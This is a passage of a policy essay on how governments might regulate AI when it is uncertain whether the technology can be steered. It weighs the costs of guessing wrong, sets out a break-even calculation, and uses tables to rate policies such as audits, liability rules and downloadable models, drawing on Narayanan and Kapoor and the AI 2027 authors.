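The American atomic bomb project started because of a false belief and continued through momentum after the belief was disproved. Refugee physicists urged the American government to act in 1939 because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, but by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was too far off to help in the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he heard, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

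### Two ways to be wrong

Nobody can yet be sure how steerable AI is, so governments have to consider what happens if they guess wrong.

| | AI is steerable | AI will run on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments try to steer it** | They prevent some harm and lose some useful products | They waste money, help less careful rivals and may neglect to prepare |
| **Governments treat it as unstoppable** | People suffer harm they could have avoided, and AI becomes harder to change | People prepare early and waste little on rules |

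A government that treats a steerable technology as unstoppable may never discover its mistake, because it never tries the rules that would have worked. Meanwhile the technology gathers momentum, as leaded petrol did, and the mistake gets harder to correct each year. Some of the harm is permanent, as it was for the children who breathed the lead.

A government that tries to steer an unstoppable technology usually learns that it can't, because people smuggle the product in or foreign rivals overtake its own companies. It can then repeal the rule, as the Commerce Department did after eighteen days. But some rules remain long after the reasons for them have gone. The American rule on streptococcus vaccines lasted for more than 25 years, and officials with the power to approve AI models may not want to give it up. The worst outcome is that a government believes its rules are working and neglects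 its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor compare nonproliferation to a dam, which does more damage when it breaks if nobody downstream has prepared.

Mistakes are somewhat easier to undo when a government has tried to steer AI, as long as the attempt loses little if it fails and doesn't replace preparation. Suppose a rule brings a net benefit of 50 if AI is steerable and a loss of 2 if it isn't. The rule is worth trying if the chance that AI is steerable is more than 2 in 52, or about 4%. If the loss would be 40, the chance has to be more than 40 in 90, or about 44%.

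Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because AI has no close precedent and experts' estimates of its risks differ enormously. They also doubt that anyone can measure the costs and benefits. Their objection is much stronger against the expensive rule than the cheap one, because someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% would disagree about the expensive rule but would both try the cheap one.

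People with very different expectations of AI already agree on many inexpensive measures. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. In November 2025, three of its contributors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a company that rapidly improved its AI in secret would be dangerous. Their forecasts have held up less well than their recommendations. They expected AI to be unable to work alone for long until it could do nearly everything people do, but today's agents work alone for hours.

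The table below gives rough judgements of some of the policies in dispute.

| Policy | If AI is steerable | If AI will run on regardless | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI companies and protection for whistleblowers | Shows regulators where to act | Gives earlier warning | Yes |
| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | Limits misuse | Limits misuse | Hardly any need |
| Wage insurance and wider share ownership | Helps people who change jobs | Helps people whose work loses its value | Partly |
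| Liability for makers | Encourages safer designs | Compensates some victims | Yes, by a new law |
| Tests before release, with a power to delay | Stops some dangerous models | Gives defenders a few months | Only with time limits and courts |
| A long pause in one country | Prevents harm at home and loses benefits | Moves the work abroad | Yes, but the country has to catch up |
| Models that anyone can download | Spreads power more widely | Spreads dangerous abilities too | No |

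The first three work tolerably well in both cases, and the next two work reasonably well if governments design them carefully. A person can therefore support them without settling the argument about technology. *AI is not normal technology* even argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct because their premise is wrong, since it is especially important not to slow down the people who defend against an abnormal technology.

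Downloadable models are the hardest case, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They cautiously favour these models for keeping power out of the hands of a few companies, but admit that the models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course. A government can change its policy on future models, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Delaying each release by a few months would give hospitals and software companies time to repair the flaws that the model can find, but it would also leave the model's maker in sole control of it for those months.
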